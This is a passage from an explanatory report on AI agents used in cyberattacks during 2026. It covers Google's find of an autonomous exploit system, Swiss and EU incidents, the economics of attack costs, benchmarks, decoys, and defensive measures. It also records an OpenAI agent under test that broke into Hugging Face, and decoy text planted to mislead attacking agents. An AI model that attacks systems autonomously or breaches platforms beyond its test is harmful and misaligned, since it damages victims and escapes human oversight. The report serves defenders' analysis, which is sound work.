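On 16 November, three days after the FBI's alert, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported an attack system that had gone further. Attackers had used a fully autonomous system against real targets. The tracker is a quarterly series of reports on how attackers use AI. In the September edition, Google had said it had not seen such use, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*.

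The evidence came from a server that the attackers had left exposed to the internet. It was running a system that Google calls exploit_agent. The system watched for new patches to popular web software, worked out which flaw each patch fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. No person had to approve any step. It therefore targeted known vulnerabilities that owners had not yet patched.

Google's investigators found the software itself, data stolen from victims, and scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and planting hidden control programs on web servers. One script removed rival attackers' control programs. The investigators inferred that the operator probably speaks Russian, because comments in the code are in Russian, but they did not name a group or a state. They also inferred from the stolen data that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education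 websites.

#### Which parts ran without a person?

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes what Google's analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. But Otto quotes Google as saying, more narrowly, that attackers had managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop", which covers getting in but not necessarily what happened next.

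Neither Otto nor Riley says whether agents or a person ran the scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords. The stolen data proves that the operator had broken into some systems, but not that the automated system did so alone, since the operator could have used the same server for manual attacks. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, according to Matthews (2026) in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*.

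A person must also have built and started the system, but this human role came at the beginning, before there was any particular victim. In the 2025 campaign, an operator chose each target and approved each exploitation. Without those steps, the system lacks a point at which a person might have noticed a false finding, although a failed exploit would also expose one.

Models under test also entered real companies' systems in 2026, and Otto mentions an OpenAI agent that broke into the development platform Hugging Face.

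#### More ordinary cases in the same report

Google's other examples involved less autonomy. One attacker used an open-source framework called Cairn during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector. Between late August and early October, another used a customised version of PentAGI, one of the frameworks the NCSC named, to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities. Riley describes these frameworks as automating separate steps of live intrusions. Being scanned does not make the Asian organisations victims of successful attacks.

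John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Newsweek that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but with much greater speed and scale.

Riley reports a faster case than Microsoft's. In late August 2026, attackers began exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software. Four days after the flaws became public, a new campaign hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet traffic, found that one foothold led to administrator control of a whole group of machines within minutes.

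Investigators infer that the attackers used language models to write their exploits. Security researchers showed this was possible by using the models to write exploits themselves within a day of disclosure. Riley does not say whether an agent also took over the machines, and an ordinary script could have done that just as quickly.

### Switzerland's five cases

Companies and agencies that investigate attacks can choose which ones to publish, but the Swiss government's cybersecurity agency has given a count. On 26 November its director, Florian Schütz, told the public broadcaster SRF that the agency had confirmed five attacks with AI agents, the first in Switzerland. The Hacker News reports that four of them succeeded.

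Three of the five attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes suppliers of electricity, drinking water and telecommunications. Two of those three succeeded but caused no major disruption. Small and medium-sized companies were also attacked. The agency did not name the victims, and the attackers are unknown.

Four successes out of five can't be read as the rate at which agents succeed, because the organisations came forward voluntarily and a company is far more likely to notice and report an intrusion than a failed attempt. When Microsoft looked at everyone a single group had targeted, it found that most of the attempts had failed. In an advisory two days earlier, the Swiss agency had said that agents compromised the victims' systems in every case it then knew of. Neither the advisory nor the interview explains why the count changed.

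The agency has said little about how it identified the agents or what people did. Its advisory describes such agents in general as able to find weaknesses and carry out attacks on their own, attack many targets in parallel, and change methods when defences respond. The agency named two frameworks as examples of tools available online, but did not say which tools the attackers used in the five cases. It also reported that the number of freely available AI attack tools had nearly doubled since October, but that figure does not measure how many people use them.

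Italy's national incident response team made a stronger claim about speed in the same week. According to The Hacker News, the team had itself observed cases in which agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours, without human input. The article does not give the number of systems or name any victims.

### The attack on the European Commission

The European Commission detected an attack on its systems on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four days later, after an initial investigation, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The attack became public on 19 November, when Politico reported it and Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) describes it as the first cyberattack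 using an AI tool that the EU had reported.

The attack reportedly disrupted staff services such as payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days. But Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the Commission itself took several services offline as a precaution. The length of the disruption is therefore a poor measure of what the attackers achieved.

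Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach "affecting Commission staff as a whole". That wording does not rule out a smaller breach, and the Commission told Martin's outlet that it had notified affected individuals. Regnier knew of no ransom demand, and he declined to name the attackers, describe the scale of the attack or confirm that it was over.

He did not name the tool either. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) cites an EU official who told Politico that CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's institutions, had identified it as ARTEX. This is plausible because attackers were using ARTEX widely at the time, but the Commission has not confirmed it. Regnier called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign", which does not specify how much of it people directed.

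### How investigators recognise an agent

In most of these cases, investigators never saw an agent's instructions or reasoning. Anthropic could read what the 2025 group sent to its model, and Google had the attackers' software. A victim usually has only records of what reached its network, and has to infer from them who or what sent it.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a notice dated 5 December, describes the signs of these attacks that the bureau looks for. The notice uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, including the same commercial and open-weight models that other agencies discuss. The signs include very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found passwords. Particular frameworks may also leave recognisable names in network traffic and files.

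Speed alone is weak evidence that an agent was acting, because scripts are fast too. A request that changes sensibly after an unfamiliar error is better evidence. Even then, the records may not show whether a person approved the next step, especially if approval took only a few minutes, as it did in 2025.

These signs make a fast, careless agent easier to recognise than one that works slowly or that a skilled person supervises closely. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent highly autonomous attacks and miss many in which an agent did only part of the work. Some of the rise since September may also reflect better recognition, because agencies and companies were learning what to look for. But better recognition is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the FBI, the NCSC, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have different sources of information and all reported within about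 six weeks that attackers were using these frameworks.

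## How do agents change the time and money an attack takes?

Agents can cut the cost of many attack steps to a few dollars and finish some of them in minutes. The whole attack speeds up by less because people still do part of the work, and their time can cost more than the model. Attackers therefore gain most when one person can run many attacks at once.

### When only part of the work gets faster

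Computer designers use a rule called Amdahl's law to calculate the effect of speeding up part of a job. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by this factor:

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Suppose an attack takes a person ten hours, and an agent can do eight hours of that work 20 times faster. Those eight hours shrink to 24 minutes, but the other two hours remain. The attack now takes 2.4 hours, so it is about 4.2 times faster.

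| Share of the time automated | Overall gain with an agent 20 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.2 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 6.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 16.8 times | 100 times |

The ceiling is the gain if the agent's part took no time. In the 80% case, making the agent ten times faster would raise the gain only from 4.2 to 4.9, while giving the original agent half of the remaining human work would raise it to 6.9.

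The rule assumes that the human part does not grow, but agents add to it when someone has to check their results. In the 90% case, an extra hour of checking would lengthen the attack from 1.45 hours to 2.45 and reduce the gain from 6.9 to about 4.1. An approval that takes two minutes to give can also delay an attack by eight hours if the operator is asleep.

Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign can't be used as p, because it may not be a share of the time. Suppose a ten-hour attack consists of 100 actions, of which 90 take two minutes each and 10 take 42 minutes each. An agent that does the 90 short actions performs 90% of the actions but saves at most three of the ten hours. If it does them 20 times faster than a person, the whole attack becomes only about 1.4 times faster.

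A count of actions can also make the gain look too small. In the two examples for which Anthropic gave times, the operator was busy for only 3% to 5% of the total. That is a share of the time after automation, whereas p is a share of the time before it. If the agent worked 20 times faster than a person, those jobs would have taken about 19 times as long by hand. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has published how much faster the agent actually was. The intrusions that took under three hours can't be used to measure a speed-up either, because there is no time for the same work done by hand.

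### Many attacks at once

Running several agents at once raises the number of attacks without shortening any of them. Adding agents does little for a chain of steps that depend on each other. It helps much more when the agents attack different targets.

How much agents help depends on whether the human work must be repeated for each target. In the 90% case, each attack includes an hour of human work. If every target needs its own hour, one person can handle at most ten attacks in ten hours, however many agents they run. If one hour of preparation serves every target, the same person could start 100 attacks after that hour. The automated system that Google found on an exposed server was closer to the second case, because nobody had to approve each exploit.

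ClawBeat's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense* (2026), a machine-written summary of an opinion piece, describes a campaign in which eight agents working in parallel attacked Asian governments. They carried out twelve waves of attacks in four days and compromised 85 government accounts. That is about 21 accounts a day, but the summary doesn't include the number of failed attempts or the time each account took.

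*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that failed attempts and invented results do little to hold back a skilled criminal who is short mainly of human labour and wants to maximise profit across many victims. This is reasonable when a failure uses only the model's time, but if someone has to look into each failure, it uses up the labour the attacker is short of. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes hackers as turning into "AI agent babysitters", which suggests that many attacks still take up some of a person's time.

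### The cost of a success

Human time also limits how cheap an attack can become. The average cost of one success is:

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{\text{model cost}+\text{human hours}\times\text{wage}}{\text{success rate}}$$

The model cost and human hours are for a single attempt. Dividing by the success rate accounts for failed attempts, since an attacker who succeeds one time in four needs four attempts, on average, to get one success.

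As an invented example, suppose an attempt uses $5 of model time and 0.1 hours of supervision at $60 an hour, and succeeds 25% of the time. Each attempt costs $11, so each success costs $44. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example.

| Change | Model cost | Supervision | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $6 | 25% | $44 |
| Model 90% cheaper | $0.50 | $6 | 25% | $26 |
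| Model free | $0 | $6 | 25% | $24 |
| Half the supervision | $5.00 | $3 | 25% | $32 |
| Twice the success rate | $5.00 | $6 | 50% | $22 |
| Model 90% cheaper, no supervision | $0.50 | $0 | 25% | $2 |

After the model's price falls by 90%, $24 of the remaining $26 cost pays for six minutes of human supervision. Doubling the success rate saves more than making the model free, because it halves spending on both the model and supervision.

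Labour also made up most of the cost in Yu and colleagues' trial with experienced testers, where the model's fees came to about 5% of the testers' pay. A free model would have cut the total cost by less than 5%.

Attackers with lower wages benefit more from cheap models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a salary of about $30,000 a year for a Russian cyber expert, or roughly $15 an hour for a full-time job. At that wage, a success in the invented example costs $26 with the original model and $8 with the cheaper one.

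These are averages, and the actual cost can vary considerably. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 25% success rate has a 32% chance of failing four times in a row. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the attacker needs 11 attempts, which cost $121 in total.

### What a larger budget buys attackers and defenders

Most tests give agents a generous budget and report how often they succeed. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) instead limits spending on each attempt, usually to $2.10, and compares attack with defence. The attack agents tried the 39 Cybench challenges. The defence agents searched security logs to answer 31 questions about two simulated incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Each agent tried every task three times without being told its budget. The last tests ran in July 2026.

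To find out what the extra money bought, the team rescored the completed runs, counting only what each agent had achieved before it spent $0.80.

| Model | Attack challenges solved, at $0.80 and at the full budget | Defence points earned, at $0.80 and at the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |

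Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attack agents improve with more spending, while defence depends more on using tools well. The results for Opus and DeepSeek fit this, but GPT-5.5 gained more on defence. Starting scores explain much of the pattern, because a model that already solves 91.5% of the challenges has little left to gain. The difference between attack and defence is smaller when gains are measured as a share of what each model had missed at $0.80. With a larger budget, the models recovered about 30% to 43% of that share on attack. On defence, two of them recovered 27% to 30%, and DeepSeek recovered nothing.

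Attack agents used the money to explore for longer, run more commands and recover from false starts, while defence agents often spent it on more searches after they had already missed the important evidence. Doubling DeepSeek's defence budget to $4.20 raised its score by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The defence scores may partly reflect answers the models had memorized. The incidents come from a public dataset that the software company Splunk released in 2017. Given only the questions and no logs, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 50.0%. Extra spending can't improve an answer that a model has already memorized, so it might help defenders more in a new incident.

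Even on attack, the last successes cost more than the earlier ones. DeepSeek's runs cost $30.43 up to the $0.80 limit, or about $0.34 per successful attempt. Continuing to the full budget cost another $18.45 and produced about 12 more successes, at roughly $1.53 each.

Refusals can make a model look cheaper than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest reported cost per solved challenge, at $0.42, because it refused 106 of its 117 attack attempts and refusals cost almost nothing. It solved only 9.4% of the challenges. After OpenAI verified the team's account, it solved 87.2%, although other conditions may also have changed between the two runs.

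### Falling model prices

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. If hacking follows the same pattern, an ability that only an expensive model has today could become cheap within months.

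But their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that puts the yearly fall between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. It also cites an estimate based on the "cost-of-pass", which resembles the cost per success without the human part. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

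Less evidence comes from hacking itself. AISI's median cost for taking over its Zero Energy range fell by more than half between GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test on one serious flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The best model from eight months earlier had run for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding the flaw. A newer model found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells security testing and chose a single flaw, and finding a new flaw is not a routine task. The example still shows that better models can save money by succeeding where older ones failed, as well as by doing the same work for less.

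The cost of supervision limits how much attackers save as models get cheaper. If the price of model use fell 13-fold each year, the $5 of model use in the invented example would cost $0.38 after one year and $0.03 after two. The cost per success would drop from $44 to about $26 in the first year, but by less than $2 in the second. An attacker who can do without supervision can keep nearly all of the saving or spend it on longer runs and more attempts.

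### Cheap open-weight models

Open-weight models put downward pressure on prices because people who run them pay only for the computing. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers are increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models.

A model that is cheaper per token can cost more per successful attack. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheaper model per token, cost about $0.48 per successful attack attempt, compared with $0.39 for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek refused none of the attempts, but its agent averaged 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5's, so it probably also took longer.

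Open-weight models did better in *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), which introduces a scaffold that runs several agents in parallel. The paper uses ExploitGym, a test with 869 cases, where an exploit counts only if it uses the intended vulnerability. The last column below is calculated from the published yields per $1,000.

| System | Cost per case | Successful exploits | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
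| DoGNAVY-Exploit with GLM-5.3 | $20.91 | 157 | About $116 |
| GPT-5.5 | $35.43 | 129 | About $239 |

Both systems failed on more than 80% of cases, so each success cost far more than the price per case. The scaffold cost only about $53 per success with the older GLM-5.2, so the newest model was not the cheapest way to get an exploit. The scaffold may account for much of the advantage over GPT-5.5.

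Open-weight models also keep catching up with older closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Chinese model whose weights became public in November with an Anthropic model from June. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. Neither model could take over Zero Energy, and the networks had no human defenders.

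The cost of supervision can change which model is cheaper per success. Suppose a model that costs $0.50 per attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and one that costs $5 succeeds 25% of the time. Without supervision, the cheap model costs $5 per success and the expensive one $20. With $6 of supervision per attempt, they cost $65 and $44. Comparisons that count only model fees therefore overstate how useful weak, cheap models are to someone who has to supervise them.

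### What attackers pay in practice

Researchers normally pay the model's list price, but some attackers pay much less or nothing. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who offer access at 70% to 90% below the usual subscription price. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that many resellers rely on stolen credentials because they can't make a profit if they buy access at full price. Shivam (2026) reports that CrowdStrike has also identified growing abuse of companies' AI accounts.

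ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that an attacker spent three weeks using access stolen from METR, at an average cost of nearly $29,000 a day. METR's staff did not notice because their own experiments also use large volumes of tokens. The bill is a poor guide to what an attack costs, since the attacker may have used the models for something else or resold the access.

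Stolen access can bring an attacker's model cost close to zero, but the cost of supervision remains. In the invented example, a 70% to 90% discount on model use lowers the cost per success from $44 to between $26 and $30. Discounts are worth more to an attacker whose agents run unsupervised for days.

Model fees are also only one of a criminal group's expenses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites an estimate that some groups spend at least $100,000 a month on salaries, servers, tools and access, which it suggests could cover a team of ten. Ten salaries of $30,000 a year would come to $25,000 a month, leaving most of the money for other expenses. Groups that rent ransomware may also give its provider about 20% of each ransom. Agents could replace some of this spending, such as the $10,000 to $50,000 a group might pay for an exploit, but they don't reduce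 the provider's share.

### Costs missing from the published figures

The price given for a successful run may not include the cost of failed runs. If AISI's $42 per run covers only Kimi's successful runs, and failed runs cost the same, then with three successes in ten attempts the full cost is $140 per success.

RAND's total of under $20 for its challenges and the $18 an hour for ARTEMIS cover the cost of running the models but not of paying the people who watched them. dos Santos reports $2.68 to $3.63 per confirmed finding with a specialised scaffold, and $8.26 for Claude Opus 4.8 without it, partly because that model used tokens on invented findings. Those figures include the model's wasted work, but apparently not the human time needed to confirm the findings. dos Santos estimates that a junior tester would charge $1,200 to $2,400 for similar coverage, 10 to 21 times as much as the agent,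 but did not time one doing the work. The practice network was also deliberately vulnerable, which made the agent's work look cheaper than it would be elsewhere.

A thorough check can cost far more than the attempt itself, though attackers can often skip it. *PentestJudge* (2025) compares experts with AI models in reviewing how an agent behaved during a test. Its figures imply that a human review costs about $94 per run, or 47 minutes at $120 an hour. Adding that to each attempt in the invented example would raise the cost per success from $44 to about $420. An AI model did the review for $0.82, but it scored only 0.74 out of 1 for accuracy.

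Someone has to set up the agent, arrange servers and choose targets before the first attempt. If this preparation costs $10,000, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each success for an attacker who succeeds ten times, but only $10 for one who succeeds a thousand times. Large operations can therefore get much closer to the published prices than small ones. A ready-made framework such as ARTEX narrows the gap between large and small operations.

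**The risk of being caught.** In *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026), no model completed its task without conspicuous mistakes in more than 54% of runs. An attack that defenders notice and stop may be worth nothing, so the success rate in the formula should exclude it. If defenders stopped half of the successes in the invented example, each remaining success would cost $88 instead of $44. A detected attacker can also lose servers, accounts or their freedom. A 1% chance per attempt of losing $2,000 worth of equipment and accounts would add $80 to the original $44 per success, far more than the attacker could save by using a free model.

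## Do faster and cheaper attempts lead to more successful attacks?

Cheaper attempts lead to more successful attacks only when they find a weakness and nobody stops them in time. Agents have clearly made attempts cheaper and more common, but by early December 2026 the published figures did not show whether successful attacks had increased. The most detailed figures cover a period before agentic offensive frameworks spread.

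### Old weaknesses at new speed

Britain's NCSC is fairly reassuring about the techniques agents use. Agents exploit old weaknesses with ordinary tools, so ordinary protections still work, and Martin quotes the agency's judgement that these protections can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. An agent can try a stolen password on every service a company owns, but the password is useless on an account that requires a passkey, a login tied to the user's device. Similarly, once a flaw is patched, agents can't exploit it however many of them try. On this view, the number of exploitable weaknesses matters far more than the price of an attempt, and organisations already know how to fix most of them.

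Recent attacks on banks fit this reading. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a criminal group that began using the ARTEX framework against financial companies in October. Jones's *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector* (2026) reports that the group operates from Cambodia, used conventional tools alongside ARTEX, and broke in through familiar kinds of website flaws.

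Google, the FBI and others put more weight on speed, scale and attackers' shrinking need for people. Many organisations have been safe mainly because attackers lacked the time to examine them closely. Cheap agents remove that protection, even if attackers use the same techniques against the same weaknesses.

Faster attacks also leave defenders less time to respond. Google has seen attackers go from a first compromised account to deep access in about four hours, and in one case in 15 minutes, according to *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* by Tracebit, which sells decoys that detect intruders.

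The two sides largely agree on the facts. Google's chief threat analyst also says attackers mostly go after known, unfixed problems, and the NCSC calls the frameworks "an uplift in capability". In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "capability", which can mean a technique nobody had before or a result few attackers previously had the resources to achieve.

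Both readings can be right. If each attempt on an organisation succeeds independently with probability q, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row illustrates the NCSC's point that no number of attempts gets through a defence without openings. The middle row is closer to Google's point. An organisation with a few obscure weaknesses was fairly safe when attackers could afford ten attempts, but is not when they can afford a thousand. For the weakest organisations, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 changes little, because attackers were likely to get in anyway.

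A second agent often repeats an approach that failed for the first, so real attempts are not independent and the table exaggerates the effect of repetition. But an organisation must keep working to stay in the bottom row, because new flaws appear every month.

### How fast defenders patch

Verizon (2026) found that 31% of the breaches in its latest annual data began with an exploited vulnerability. That put exploitation ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years.

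Repairs slowed over the same period. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the American government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations patched more than before but still fell behind, which Verizon blames on the growing number of flaws.

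The advantage of attacking faster depends on how fast the defender responds. The table compares an attacker who arrives ten days after a vulnerability is disclosed with one who arrives after one day. It assumes that owners patch at a steady rate, so the share of systems still vulnerable halves at regular intervals.

| Time in which owners patch half of their open systems | Still open after 10 days | Still open after 1 day | Gain from arriving earlier |
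|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 85% | 98% | 1.2 times |
| 3 days | 10% | 79% | 8 times |
| 12 hours | Almost none | 25% | Far more than 8 times |

Attackers were already fast enough to beat organisations that patch slowly, so extra speed helps them most against those that patch within a few days and used to finish before most attacks began. This helps explain why the NCSC now asks for patching within hours. Even then, a quarter of the systems in the last row are still open to attack after a day, though that is far better than 98%. The example leaves out systems that nobody ever patches, so the figures in its first row are probably too low.

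Patching quickly will also get harder. According to The Record, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel's developers alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Someone has to install each patch on a system to remove the weakness there.

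### Are agents easy to notice?

The NCSC considers the current frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect. Tracebit relays three examples from Google's investigators. One agent produced 240 log entries while trying to extend its access to a server. Another listed more than 110,000 items in a company's directory of users and machines. A third used an application's notification feature to email more than 1,300 employees.

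Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, is less optimistic. In the autumn's attacks on South Korean financial companies, the requests were correctly formed, came from dozens of addresses in several countries and did not look suspicious individually. Defenders could detect the intrusion only by combining weak signs, such as a single session reading an unusual number of customers' records.

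These accounts probably describe different stages or kinds of attack. An agent exploring an unfamiliar network has to try many things, most of which fail visibly, whereas an agent that has already found a service that returns customer records can keep repeating an ordinary request.

Noise also helps defenders only if someone acts on it. Tracebit points out that someone has to pick those 240 entries out of everything else that happened in the same hour. Suppose an alert arrives after five minutes and a security team needs an hour to investigate and shut the intruder out. The team would stop a four-hour intrusion early but would be 50 minutes too late for one that took 15 minutes. Vehent argues that the attacker's cost per target is collapsing, while the defender pays as much as ever to investigate each alert and has more of them.

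The NCSC warns that later frameworks may be quieter. At present, attackers have little reason to wait for them if a fast, noisy agent finishes before anyone responds, but that would change if defenders got better at stopping such agents. Models currently seem to have limited skill at working quietly, judging by Dawson and Wood's tests. An agent that slowed down to avoid notice would also give defenders back some of the time they have lost.

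### Blocklists, rate limits and decoys

Lists of network addresses and files to block go out of date quickly for the attack framework ARTEX, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so victims have no copy to find. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 builds from 11 modified versions and found that agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes. Half of the ARTEX control panels that researchers could see online were reachable for eight days or less, so even a week-old list would miss much of what is running. The Hacker News recommends using such lists to search old records but relying on ARTEX's behaviour to detect it, since behaviour differs less between versions.

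Rate limits, which cap how many requests a service accepts in a given time, have a similar weakness if they count requests by IP address. The traffic in the South Korean attacks came from too many addresses for such limits to stop it. A cap on how many customer records one session can read seems more promising, because it targets a sign that Vehent found in those attacks. The cap would matter less if the services had checked whether each user was entitled to each record, which Vehent treats as the more basic fix.

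The evidence for decoys is better, although it comes from Tracebit, a company that sells them. A decoy is a fake account, password or similar item that legitimate users have no reason to use, so any use of it is a strong sign of an intruder. Tracebit gave agents limited access to a copy of a company's cloud systems and let a modified version of ARTEX try to gain higher permissions or reach protected data.

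| | No traps | Nine traps |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 60 | 59 |
| Runs in which agents reached an objective | 58 (97%) | 11 (19%) |
| Runs in which agents touched a decoy | – | 59 (100%) |

In most runs, the agents touched a decoy within five minutes. If the runs were independent, a result of 59 out of 59 would be consistent with a true rate of about 95% or more.

The traps raised an alarm, and some also contained text meant to mislead the agents, such as a fake security report that labelled vulnerable systems as decoys. The fall from 97% to 19% apparently comes from confusing or delaying the agents, so it does not measure how well a security team would have used the alarms. The misleading text may work less well on later models, but the alarms may last longer because an agent that searches widely will touch many things and is likely to trigger them.

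Tracebit built both the network and the decoys, and real companies may place theirs less well. The agents still reached an objective in about one run in five.

### Agents on the defending side

Defenders can use agents too. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* presents joint work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems before an attack, detect and investigate intrusions, and automate the response. Futurescot describes the NCSC's vision of "red" agents that look for weaknesses in an organisation's own systems and "blue" agents that contain breaches as they happen.

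However, the agency expects attackers to gain more in the short term. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), David Chismon argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. He gives two main reasons, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

An attacker's agent gets clear feedback because an exploit either works or fails, but a defender's agent often doesn't, because a quiet network may contain an intruder nobody has noticed. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a defensive agent acts on the systems it is supposed to protect. If it installs a faulty patch or blocks the wrong traffic, it can cause the disruption an attacker wanted. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it, which slows defenders to human speed while attackers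 are becoming less limited by it.

Kassianik and colleagues' tests, in which extra spending generally helped attack agents more than defence agents, offer some support for Chismon's argument, but it applies much more strongly to responding than to finding weaknesses. A company that runs an attack agent against its own network gets the same clear signal as a criminal, and can get it before the criminal attacks. Repairing the weaknesses is harder, because someone has to approve changes that might interrupt the business.

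The British government is already running this kind of search. It planned a four-week trial called Project DROMOS, then extended it to live government networks, where AI systems found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. It has set aside £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of agents that will detect and block attacks.

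The NCSC thinks the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" in the longer run, Martin reports. Defenders own the systems, so they can monitor and change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The agency also says defenders will have to invest to realise that advantage, which is consistent with Chismon's warning. For now, Chismon recommends low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and continuing to improve security by traditional means.

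### What AI companies can restrict

AI companies can close attackers' accounts. Vehent recalls that Microsoft and OpenAI disabled accounts belonging to five state-linked groups in February 2024, and that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025. Anthropic's bans cut short the 2025 espionage campaign. Vehent objects that this control exists only while the attacker chooses to be a customer. The attackers in South Korea mainly used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model that people can run on their own machines without an account that a company could close.

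Under a verified-access programme, an AI company instead checks who a customer is, then allows that customer security work it would refuse to others. The effect can apparently be large, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of Kassianik and colleagues' attack challenges until OpenAI verified their account, and then solved most of them. Such a programme can help defenders while withholding most of the model's attack capability from unverified users. It depends on customers keeping their accounts secure, since attackers already steal access to AI models.

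These restrictions matter most for the strongest closed models, and only for the few months before open models catch up. Defenders can benefit from that time if they use the better models to find and fix weaknesses first, though an organisation that takes 43 days to install each patch will benefit much less.

Withdrawing an attack framework has even less effect once people have copied it. Researchers counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and 24 November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the developer removed the code in October. New panels rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week. An English translation went online the same day the original came down.

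This does not prove that the removal backfired, because publicity about the attacks probably attracted users anyway. The count is also a poor measure of crime, because many of the panels belong to researchers and authorised testers, and a panel that moves to a new address is counted twice.

### The outcome figures for 2026

Verizon's annual report is the largest available source, covering more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. But the incidents in its 2026 edition happened between November 2024 and October 2025, before attackers began using frameworks such as ARTEX. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to slow patching than to AI.

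The report therefore gives a baseline for judging later years. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, featured in 48% of breaches, up from 44% a year earlier. These are shares, so they can rise even if the number of ransomware attacks does not. 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, so a break-in can succeed technically without earning the criminal any money. Help Net Security notes that payments have continued to decline.

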